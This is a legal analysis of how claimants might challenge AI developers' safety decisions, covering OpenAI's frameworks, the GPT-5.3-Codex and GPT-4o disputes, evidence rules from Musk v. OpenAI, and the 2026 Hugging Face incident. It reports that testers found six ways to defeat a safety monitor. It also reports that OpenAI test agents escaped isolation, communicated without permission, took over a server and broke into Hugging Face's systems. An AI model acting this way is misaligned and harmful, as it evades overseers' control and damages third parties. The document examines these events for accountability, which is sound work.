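The Preparedness Framework remains the better evidence for a claim about the mission. It opens by quoting the mission and presents safe development as a way to pursue it. In announcing the newer document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, which would make it hard to dismiss as an outdated policy paper. The framework may also matter indirectly under SB 53, because OpenAI could break the law's ban on misleading statements by falsely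 announcing that a model had met it, even though it is not the company's official framework.

### Did GPT-5.3-Codex need more safeguards?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman called it the company's first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity. High is the level below Critical, and roughly means that a model could remove obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

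It based that decision partly on three sets of tests. In one, models tried to carry out complete attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials, so a pass could mean anything from one success to 16. The raw results would show how many times each model succeeded in each scenario.

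The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the Preparedness Framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The group argued that the release broke SB 53. OpenAI had not yet published the Frontier Governance Framework.

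OpenAI replied that the model needed those safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction. The company had called the framework's wording "ambiguous" in the system card and promised to clarify it. It told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

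Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. He also co-wrote Not For Private Gain, so the two groups' criticisms are not fully independent. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

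The critics' reading of the framework seems better. Its list of required safeguards for High cybersecurity includes protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear beside the list, in a description of the risk. OpenAI's reading has some support, because that description explains why the safeguards are there, and an appendix lets OpenAI address misalignment by showing that a model cannot act autonomously.

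But OpenAI would need good evidence of that, and it acknowledged in the card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. The other evidence is mixed. OpenAI thought the network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work. However, the model solved none of the complex, multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it.

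OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring of internal use would be inadequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, because OpenAI reviewed the model's actions only after they happened. If the critics are right about the wording, OpenAI has almost admitted that it lacked a required safeguard.

A claimant would still have to identify the decision that the disputed requirement covers. News coverage focused on the public release, but the requirement concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI. The company may have approved that use on a different date, and the card does not give the date of that approval. Without it, the claimant cannot show which safeguards were missing at the time.

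There is also little evidence that the breach, if it was one, was deliberate. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. If older minutes show that the Safety Advisory Group had always read the rule OpenAI's way, the problem looks like poor drafting. If a reviewer warned in January that the model needed more safeguards, and executives decided the rule was ambiguous only after learning that they could not finish those safeguards in time, the release looks much closer to a knowing breach. Drafts of the note and reviewers' comments on it would be the best evidence.

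The card also discloses something close to an exception to the framework. Outside testers, using earlier models, spent 1,375 hours attacking one of the model's safeguards, an automated monitor for dangerous requests. They found six methods that defeated it on every sample request. OpenAI decided that these were "not blocking" and that it would fix them later, because users would still face other safeguards. The framework allows this because it requires sufficient rather than perfect protection. A claimant would want the full Safeguards Report to see whether anyone disagreed with the decision.

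California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and the dispute still seemed unresolved in September 2026. The same complaint about a new model would be weaker today because the Frontier Governance Framework lacks the disputed requirement.

### Was GPT-4o's testing too short?

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its safety testing into about a week. An employee told the newspaper that OpenAI "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on safety, though the launch had been stressful for its teams.

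The allegation reached the courts in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI and Altman. Their 16-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with GPT-4o. They alleged that Altman had brought the launch forward to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). They also alleged that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to look for dangerous behaviour, Tech Policy Press reported. In June 2026, two more lawsuits, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), repeated the claim about the week of testing.

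The three lawsuits are not independent of the newspaper article, so they add less evidence than they may appear to. Both the Raine and Carrier cases rely on the remark about the party. None of the three has yet made public a test schedule, a list of skipped tests or a message from Altman refusing more time.

The Raines' lawyers found useful evidence about safeguards. In July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required its model to refuse to discuss self-harm. TIME reported that the company changed them shortly before GPT-4o's launch, so that the model should stay in the conversation but not encourage self-harm. A claimant can compare the timing of this change with the launch. The change does not prove that OpenAI was careless, because a flat refusal might also harm someone in a crisis. Records of which experts the company consulted would help show why it made the change.

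The family also expects to prove that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release and that Ilya Sutskever resigned over it, according to the Tech Justice Law Project. Written objections from May 2024 would be far better evidence than the lawsuits' current allegations. The claim about Sutskever needs more support, since he did not name a model when he announced that he was leaving.

A week of testing may be enough, because automated tests can finish within hours and a company can begin preparing them long before the final week. A claimant should compare the original test plan with what the team had completed by launch. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card only in August 2024, about three months after the release, so the card alone cannot establish what was complete at launch. As with the Deployment Safety Board's reviews of GPT-4, dated approvals would be stronger evidence than staff members'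 memories of a rushed process.

More testing also might not have prevented the harm. OpenAI's framework was mostly about catastrophic risks, and months of testing whether GPT-4o would help with weapons or cyberattacks would have revealed little about how it treated a vulnerable teenager. The Raines' criticism of how OpenAI designed its tests is stronger. They argue that the company tested mainly with isolated prompts, although the danger grew over long conversations. They cite the system card for GPT-5, a later model, which is only indirect evidence of how OpenAI tested GPT-4o.

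Records made after the launch may be more useful. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked their son's decline but never stopped it. If staff saw such patterns across many users and OpenAI kept the model running unchanged, a claimant could challenge that decision instead of the launch. Automated flags that nobody read would be much weaker evidence.

These plaintiffs want compensation and safer products, and as users they could not sue the developer for breaching its mission. But an attorney general could use any evidence they uncover.

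### How much depends on judgment

Even a developer that completes every test may have to rely on opinion. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 assessed whether the model had crossed one of the company's thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule this out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

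That may well have been right, and asking people who use the model every day is a sensible method. But there were only 16 respondents, and they worked for the company that wanted to release the model. A claimant would want to see the exact question, how Anthropic chose the respondents, and whether anyone changed their answer.

Interpreting numerical test results still requires judgment. Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards if a model succeeds in at least 20% of its attempts at a dangerous task. In testing, the model succeeds in 27 of 150 attempts, or 18%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that fit this result, is 12% to 24%. The developer releases the model without the extra safeguards.

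The test result does not show whether the model crossed the 20% threshold, because 20% is inside the interval. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would score 18% or less about three times in ten. But 18% is still the best single estimate, so the executive who approved the release could honestly have believed that the model was below the threshold. The result therefore does not prove a knowing breach, which would be evidence of bad faith.

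The result does not prove that the model was safe either. The interval accounts only for chance, and the true danger could be higher if the testers gave the model poor tools or instructions. OpenAI's framework treats any one-time test as a lower limit on what a model can do.

The wording of the framework might decide the case. The model passed if the developer promised to compare its measured score with the threshold, but failed if the developer promised to add safeguards unless it could rule out a 20% success rate. OpenAI has sometimes taken the second approach. Its Frontier Governance Framework refers to "appropriate safety margins" and notes that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. A claimant could ask why OpenAI was cautious about GPT-5.3-Codex but not about a later model with similar results.

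To prove a knowing breach in the invented case, the claimant would need more evidence. The best might be a record of a second test, with better tools, in which the model scored 26%. If the testers sent this to the executive before the launch and were told to report only the first score, the approval would be very hard to defend as an honest judgment. A message showing that the company raised the threshold from 15% to 20% after seeing the result would also be strong evidence. In a case against the directors, the claimant would still have to show that the directors knew.

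A developer's refusal to run more tests could also be useful evidence. If the score stayed at 18%, the developer would need about 1,400 attempts to bring the top of the confidence interval below 20%. That might be cheap for an automated test but impractical for a laboratory study with human volunteers. If an engineer proposed a cheap larger test and an executive rejected it because of the launch date, that would suggest the developer preferred not to know the answer.

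Real results can be just as close. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to count as High for cybersecurity. On CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, it scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference was about three attempts out of 102. The gap was much larger in the simulated network attacks, which is one reason not to judge a release by a single score.

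### Would lawsuits make developers test less?

Critics, including the Midas Project, built much of their case about GPT-5.3-Codex from OpenAI's own system card. The company volunteered that its internal monitoring had limits, that it lacked a robust test for autonomy and that its framework was unclear. The critics would have had much less evidence if OpenAI had been less candid. If such disclosures lead to lawsuits, lawyers may advise developers to run fewer optional tests and publish shorter cards.

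This is a serious objection, and SB 53 only partly resolves it. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessment whenever they release a new or substantially modified model, so they cannot stop reporting. The law's good-faith exemption, which a California State Assembly analysis lists among the bill's amendments, should also protect a developer that makes an honest mistake about an uncertain result.

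But developers still choose many of their tests and write their own frameworks, so they can respond by promising less. OpenAI may have done this when it adopted the Frontier Governance Framework less than four months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The timing does not prove a connection, since most lawyers would recommend narrower promises once breaking them carried a penalty.

Claimants and attorneys general could limit the damage by focusing on results that a developer hid, altered or ignored. A worrying score that the company published and acted on should count in its favour. Under this approach, OpenAI would get credit for its candour about GPT-5.3-Codex even if it had misread its framework. A developer that skipped a required test would be worse off than one that ran it and published an awkward result. Avoiding tests would also carry legal risk, because directors who deliberately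 avoid learning about a danger may be acting in bad faith.

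## Which of these records could be used in court, and how soon must a claimant sue?

A record that can justify an inquiry may be inadmissible at trial. Lawyers in Elon Musk's lawsuit used Keach Hagey's March 2025 article in The Wall Street Journal to question witnesses, and a Delaware court might accept a similar article in support of a shareholder's inspection demand. But in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that jurors could not hear Hagey's article because it was hearsay, even where a lawyer had quoted it to Tasha McCauley in a deposition.

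Good evidence is also worthless if the claimant sues too late, which is how Musk lost.

### Hearsay and the ways around it

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that its contents are true. Courts distrust it because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. The rule against hearsay has many exceptions, and two matter most here.

A claimant can use an opposing party's own words against it. In federal and Delaware courts, these include what its employees say about their work while employed there. The business-records exception covers documents that a company routinely makes around the time of the events, using information from someone who knew about them. A judge can still reject such a document if it seems untrustworthy.

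A statement is not hearsay if the claimant uses it for something other than proving that it is true. For example, if an engineer told the directors that a biological weapons test was unfinished, the claimant could use the message to prove that the directors received a warning, even if the engineer was wrong. The claimant would need other evidence to prove that the test was unfinished.

The claimant must also authenticate each document, which means showing that it is what they say it is. This is usually easy, because an author or recipient can identify the document, and courts generally accept as authentic the documents that the company handed over.

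| Record | Can a claimant use it to prove its contents? | Can it prove what directors knew? | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff message | Usually against the employer, less easily against a director | Yes, if a director received it | Whether the writer had first-hand knowledge |
| Board minutes | Yes, against the company | Yes, for those who attended | Who wrote them, and how long after the meeting |
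| System card | Yes, against the developer | Only if directors read it or its draft | Findings that came from outside testers |
| Leaked memo | As for a staff message | Only if it reached them | Whether it is genuine, and whether it is privileged |

How a staff message can be used in court depends on whom the claimant sues. An engineer works for the company, not its directors, so the engineer's message is not the directors' own statement. In a suit against the directors, the claimant may have to use the message only to show that they were warned, and call the engineer to testify about the test.

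Admissibility also depends on the court. California's state courts apply the exception only to employees with authority to speak for the company, who are usually senior. A Delaware court might therefore accept a tester's message as evidence that what it says is true, while the San Francisco Superior Court, where California would enforce the restructuring agreements, might not.

Developers also face hearsay problems. The rule that admits an opposing party's statements does not let a company introduce its own, so OpenAI could not simply show jurors a system card to prove that its safeguards worked. It would probably need the testers to testify. It could try to introduce its minutes as business records, but minutes that a lawyer wrote two months after a meeting, once a dispute had started, might not qualify.

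If a document repeats what other people said, each person's statement needs its own ground for admission. Ilya Sutskever's memo about Sam Altman claimed that Altman had been pushed out of the startup investor Y Combinator. According to the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, he got this from Mira Murati, who got it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Since none of this concerned their work at OpenAI, the passage probably couldn't be used to prove what happened at Y Combinator. The memo's claims about OpenAI's own safety reviews are more likely to be admitted, because the people in that chain were describing their jobs.

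### How the rules worked in Musk's case

Some of Musk's best evidence came from his opponents' own words. In 2017 Greg Brockman wrote in private notes that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert OpenAI without Musk. In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers held that jurors could read the notes as showing intent to deceive.

Musk also used a 2018 email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, to show what Microsoft knew. Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans, and wrote that he couldn't imagine they had meant to fund a closed, for-profit business. Although Scott might have been wrong about the donors, the email helped persuade the judge that jurors should decide whether Microsoft knew it was assisting a breach. An email from an OpenAI director asking whether the safety team knew about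 a launch date could be just as useful.

Former insiders' public statements were less useful. Gonzalez Rogers excluded a former OpenAI executive's posts of 17 May 2024 about why he had left. The posts match Jan Leike's in date and subject. Musk said he wanted them only to show that he'd had no reason to discover OpenAI's transformation sooner. She replied that they were irrelevant to that because he had already hired lawyers to investigate in 2023. The general rule on employees' statements makes a warning written shortly before a researcher resigns much more useful as evidence than a post written shortly afterwards.

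She did allow questions to Helen Toner about an article that Toner and McCauley had written for The Economist. Both were witnesses, so OpenAI could question them about it. A claimant who wants to rely on a critic's essay should call the critic as a witness.

The jury also did not hear that the attorneys general had decided not to oppose OpenAI's reorganisation. OpenAI's witnesses could mention that negotiations had taken place but not how they ended. The judge considered the press releases hearsay and noted that nobody from either office would testify. She also excluded California's agreement, which provides that it has no impact on other cases. Her ruling should not stop California from suing to enforce the agreement, because a contract or certificate is not hearsay when the dispute is about what it requires.

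#### The 2023 firing and AI safety

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, thought the magistrate judge's ruling on Altman's dismissal allowed questions about how the board had prepared, but Sutskever's lawyer thought it covered only the dismissal itself. Jurors eventually heard hours of testimony on the subject, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

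The jurors heard much less about AI safety. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence about it and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said there might one day be a trial about AI harming humanity, but "that is not this trial".

That makes the trial record less useful against a particular release, but another judge would not necessarily exclude the same evidence. Musk complained about OpenAI's corporate form. If a claimant instead alleged that directors had approved a dangerous model, the model's test results would be central to the case.

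#### What experts could say

Musk wanted testimony from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. In *Pretrial Order No. 2*, the judge permitted three of his four opinions: that AI is powerful and transformative, that it carries substantial risks without more work on how to control it, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue AGI despite those risks. OpenAI objected that Russell had not assessed its safety practices, but the judge thought his opinions could still help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitments to Musk by pursuing profit.

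She excluded Russell's fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately. That opinion drew on other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction, which he did not adopt. An expert may use such sources to form an opinion but cannot simply pass them on to the jury.

General testimony of this kind would not help much in a case about one model. The claimant would need an expert who had studied that model's raw results and could explain, for example, whether 27 successes in 150 attempts meant the model had probably crossed a threshold. The expert may rely on assumed facts, as Musk's damages expert did when he assumed that OpenAI was liable, but someone else then has to prove those facts.

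### Legal advice and internal investigations

Privilege covers a communication with a lawyer only if its main purpose is legal advice. Copying a lawyer into an email about a launch date does not make the email privileged. Giving a lawyer an existing document does not make it privileged either, as Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pointed out when Sutskever's lawyer blocked questions about who held copies of Sutskever's memo on Brockman.

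Jason Kwon's advice on GPT-4 Turbo may or may not be privileged. It was probably legal advice if Altman asked him whether OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft required a safety review, but probably not if Kwon was commenting as an executive on whether a review was worth the time. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he was sure that Kwon was still general counsel then, and Sutskever could not remember Kwon's title. A business title would weaken the claim of privilege. A claimant could also argue that OpenAI gave up some protection when jurors heard Murati describe what Kwon had told her, although this would depend on whether OpenAI had objected.

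Privilege can also cover interviews in an internal investigation, as the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* in 1981, but it does not cover the underlying facts. An engineer cannot refuse to tell a court what a test found merely because they have told the company's lawyers.

A company usually cannot rely on an investigation while keeping its contents secret. Musk accused OpenAI of selectively disclosing privileged material from WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal. Judge Gonzalez Rogers let OpenAI's witnesses say that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that it had relied on an independent investigation by a prominent firm. She did not want a separate trial about the investigation. Directors who defend a release by saying that lawyers approved it may also have to disclose the advice or drop the argument.

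A leak by an employee does not normally end the company's privilege, so lawyers who receive a leaked memo should be careful. In 2007 California's Supreme Court upheld the removal of lawyers who had studied and used an opponent's confidential notes.

#### When shareholders can see privileged documents

Shareholders can sometimes overcome privilege through the *Garner* exception, named after a 1970 federal case. Directors manage the company for its shareholders, so the court reasoned that they should not always be able to hide the company's legal advice from them. The shareholder must show good cause. Courts consider how strong the claim seems, how much stock its supporters own, whether the information is available elsewhere and whether the shareholder can identify the documents. Advice about an earlier decision is easier to get than advice about the lawsuit itself.

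Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the exception in 2014, in a case brought by a pension fund investigating alleged bribery at Walmart's Mexican subsidiary. Walmart had to hand over privileged documents about how it had handled its internal investigation. A shareholder with evidence that executives had suppressed an inquiry into a skipped safety test could make a similar argument.

Courts intend the exception to be hard to satisfy, and California's state courts have rejected it. Delaware's closed list would now exclude many of the Walmart documents from an inspection, so a shareholder might have to wait for discovery to get them. The exception also doesn't directly help anyone obtain the OpenAI Foundation's legal advice, because the Foundation has no shareholders.

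### Sealed exhibits and deleted messages

Under a typical protective order, each side can mark documents as confidential, and the other side may use them only for that lawsuit. The public has a stronger right to see evidence once a party relies on it in court.

In Musk's case, Gonzalez Rogers agreed in January 2026 to keep many documents sealed because they were irrelevant to the motions before her, but said she would reconsider if they became trial exhibits. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) required the lawyers to publish admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. each day of the trial. The parties negotiated separately over Microsoft's proprietary documents.

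Someone challenging a release could ask for the full version of an exhibit partly disclosed in another case, or ask the court in that case to loosen its protective order. In February 2026, Law360 reported that authors and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright had demanded Brockman's journal after excerpts emerged in Musk's case. OpenAI called the demand a "severe invasion of privacy".

A company must preserve relevant messages and other records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If messages are lost because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and nobody can recover or replace them, a federal court can order measures to repair the harm to its opponent. The court can tell jurors to presume that the messages were unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against it, only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. Delaware's Court of Chancery can also impose severe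 sanctions for recklessness.

A judge in the same federal district imposed such a penalty in Epic Games' antitrust suit against Google. He found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats, many of which were automatically deleted after 24 hours. In 2023 he told the jurors they could infer that the lost chats would have hurt Google's case.

Automatically deleting messages before anyone expects a lawsuit is usually lawful, so Sutskever's disappearing email to the directors probably broke no rule. A claimant who suspects a breach should therefore write to the developer early, identifying the release and asking the developer to preserve messages about it. The developer would then struggle to argue that it had not expected a claim.

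### How Musk ran out of time

Musk filed his complaint against OpenAI on 5 August 2024. Judge Gonzalez Rogers told jurors to apply a three-year limit to his claim for breach of charitable trust and a two-year limit to his claim for unjust enrichment. According to Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026), the trust claim was too late if Musk knew, or should have known, before 5 August 2021 that he could bring it, and the cutoff for the unjust enrichment claim was 5 August 2022. He sued Microsoft later, so the cutoff for his claim against it was 14 November 2021.

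The defendants could point to several early warnings. Altman had sent Musk a term sheet for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018, and OpenAI announced the subsidiary in March 2019. Musk tweeted in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and disclosed little. The judge's January order supported him on disclosure because she found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the profit cap's size or the transfer of nearly all the nonprofit's intellectual property and staff. Musk said he realised there had been a breach only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

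Gonzalez Rogers found in the same order that there was a genuine factual dispute about timing, so she left it to the jury. The verdict form had eight questions, starting with timing, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026).

Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that the claims had been filed too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge agreed with it and immediately dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft.

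Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters it was "not a technical decision" but "a substantive one". Savitt is right that the jury decided a disputed question of fact: what Musk knew or should have known. But neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached it. The verdict also does not identify which event should have alerted him, so later claimants have little guidance on how much publicity is enough to start the time limit for suing.

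Gonzalez Rogers promised a brief written ruling, and Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It is unclear whether she has issued the ruling or he has filed the appeal. An appeal would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge hinted at this.

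### When the clock starts for a release

The time limit depends on who sues and under which law.

| Claim | Usual time limit | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's claim for breach of charitable trust in California | Three years, as in Musk's case | When the donor knew or should have known of the claim |
| Shareholder's claim against directors in Delaware | Three years | At the breach, but hidden wrongdoing can pause it |
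| California attorney general's charity claim | Ten years | When the claim arises |
| California attorney general's unfair competition claim | Four years | When the claim arises |
| Penalty under SB 53 | Possibly one year | Probably at the violation |

SB 53 does not seem to set its own deadline, so California's general one-year limit for penalties owed to the state may apply. If it does, the attorney general would have until about 5 February 2027 to seek a penalty over the public release of GPT-5.3-Codex. A charity claim over the same release could be filed as late as 2036.

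Secrecy can give private claimants more time to sue. If a developer hid a failed test, a shareholder could argue that the time limit should not start running until there was some reason to suspect a problem. It usually starts once a news report or a former employee's account would lead a reasonable person to investigate, even if the claimant has no proof yet and the documents are still secret.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, for example, the public could not easily have known that Altman had not told the outside directors. Toner revealed this on a podcast in May 2024. If a donor's gift had required board approval for major releases, the donor could argue that the three years to sue started with the podcast and end in May 2027. OpenAI would reply that the donor should have asked about board approval when ChatGPT came out, so the time ran out in November 2025.

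A candid system card can also start the time limit for suing. Anyone who read the card for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 could see that OpenAI had doubts about its own framework's wording, and a watchdog's accusation soon made the dispute public. A claimant who sued in 2030 would struggle to argue that the problem had been hidden. This seems fair to developers that disclose their weaknesses, but a vague sentence deep in a long card should not count as notice of all the facts behind it. Musk made much the same argument about OpenAI's early announcements, and the judge thought it strong enough to leave to the jury.

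A new decision may start a new time limit for suing. Musk argued that Microsoft's 2023 investment was different from the earlier deals. California's Supreme Court has held that when someone breaches a recurring duty, each breach can have its own time limit. If executives learned in 2026 that an old model was dangerous and chose to keep it running, a claimant could challenge that choice even if it was too late to challenge the launch. The claimant would need evidence that executives made a decision in 2026, because the continuing effects of an earlier decision are not usually enough.

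Shareholders can easily spend a year or more seeking records before they sue. Delaware courts have sometimes paused the time limit for suing while a shareholder sues to inspect records, but relying on this is risky. A tolling agreement, in which the developer consents to pause the time limit, is safer. If the developer refuses to sign one, the shareholder may have to file before the inspection is finished, with weaker evidence.

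## How far would the public record of the 2026 Hugging Face incident support a claim?

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later published a long account of what went wrong, so the public knows more about this incident than about almost any of the releases discussed above. The account would help a claimant prove that the company tested dangerous models carelessly. It is much weaker evidence that a director breached the mission, because it does not show what any director knew before the intrusion or why OpenAI kept the tests running.

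### The decisions before the intrusion

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026.

| Date | What happened | Who knew at the time, on OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent under test exchanged messages and used the internet without permission | An internal team |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required" | On-call staff |
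| 4 July | Heavy agent activity crashed an internal server | Nobody until the next day |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident and took the server offline | The leaders responsible for incident response |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed | OpenAI does not name who approved this |
| 11–13 July | The models broke into Hugging Face's systems | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without naming OpenAI | The public |
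| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its models to the intrusion | Responders, then executives |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its models' role | The public |

OpenAI had little reason to invent facts that embarrass it, so these dates are probably right. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also supports the later dates. But the evidence about June comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took its account of the 27 June alert from the technical report.

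METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published an independent investigation on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In their summary, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they describe spending six days at OpenAI's offices trying to understand how the models had behaved. This focus on the models largely leaves out the people who let the tests continue.

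### Does the mission-only rule cover an internal test?

A claimant would challenge OpenAI's decision to keep running an unreleased model, not a decision to release one. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that only a few staff used and OpenAI never intended to release. The other model was a version of the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI was testing without its usual safeguards.

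The mission-only rule in paragraph 8 of the California agreement and paragraph 6 of Delaware's applies to "safety and security issues", not just releases. The SSC also oversees how OpenAI develops models. Whether to keep running a model that has already got around its controls is surely a safety or security issue. OpenAI would find it hard to call this an ordinary research decision, because it wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had initially understood the incident "primarily as a security issue".

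The rule covers the subject, but whether it covers the people who acted is a harder question. It binds the Group's directors and the SSC's members, but not staff such as an on-call engineer. If staff made every decision before the intrusion, the claimant would have to argue that the directors failed to supervise them, which requires proof of bad faith.

The Preparedness Framework might not help a claimant much either, because the safeguard at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute applies only to "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI could point out that few people used the research model, and the claimant could reply that the number of agents matters more than the number of users. Not For Private Gain counts roughly 1,200 agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The claimant's reading makes more sense for safety, but a court would not have to adopt it.

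### Two readings of the same events

Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's own disclosures "strongly suggest that the hack was foreseeable and avoidable". Responders had linked the suspicious activity to the evaluation ten days before the tests restarted. OpenAI had publicly stressed that monitoring its internal AI systems was important, but the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Anthropic's and Meta's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, but the group considers OpenAI's case the most serious. It says only OpenAI discovered the problem early and then failed to fix it properly.

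On this basis, the group rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule. These facts make a good case for negligence, but none of them concerns investors' interests. The group also acknowledged it did not know whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier failures.

According to OpenAI, staff missed the warnings rather than ignoring them. The leaders who handled the crash on 5 July did not know that the agents had a message board or understand why their communication mattered. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, and the models escaped through previously unknown software flaws. The company also runs such evaluations to work out which safeguards a model needs, so continuing them could serve the mission.

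OpenAI's response after 20 July was substantial. It notified Hugging Face that day, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to safety work and began requiring monitoring of models' reasoning in many more tests. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), a spokesperson said the SSC was overseeing the company's review.

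This response helps OpenAI argue that its directors took the danger seriously once they knew about it, but it cannot show that they supervised the tests properly beforehand. Part of the slowdown was also brief. OpenAI wrote on 26 August that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and Not For Private Gain reports that the company restarted its largest frontier training run two days later.

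The SSC's oversight of the review is less reassuring because the committee may have been supervising an investigation into its own failure. OpenAI says in its technical report that the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the investigation and the fixes, but it doesn't say what either body had heard before July. Paul Christiano, who joined the SSC in September, wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). Outsiders cannot yet judge the SSC's role in this incident by that standard.

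### How the five links hold up

| Link | What is public | What is missing | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A binding text | The mission and the mission-only rule | The contract defining the SSC's approval right | California's attorney general, who should already have it |
| A decision and its makers | The advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July | The names of those who decided, and any written approval | An attorney general; a shareholder only if the board took part or a court ordered more |
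| What they knew at the time | What some staff and incident leaders knew | What the SSC and the two boards heard before 20 July | An attorney general for both boards; a Group shareholder for the Group's board |
| A departure from the text, and the reason | OpenAI's statement that fixes were in place | Messages and notes about why testing resumed | An attorney general, or a private claimant in discovery |
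| A consequence a court can remedy | The intrusion and OpenAI's costly pause | The size of the losses, and whether stopping earlier would have prevented them | An attorney general or a shareholder in discovery; Hugging Face has its own records |

The text is good enough to start a case, although the dispute over who it covers could still end one.

#### Who decided

From the public record, a claimant can identify decisions but not the people who made them. The decision to restart the tests on 7 July is probably the best one to challenge. Someone had to take that step two days after OpenAI had discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server, whereas on 27 June responders let something already under way continue.

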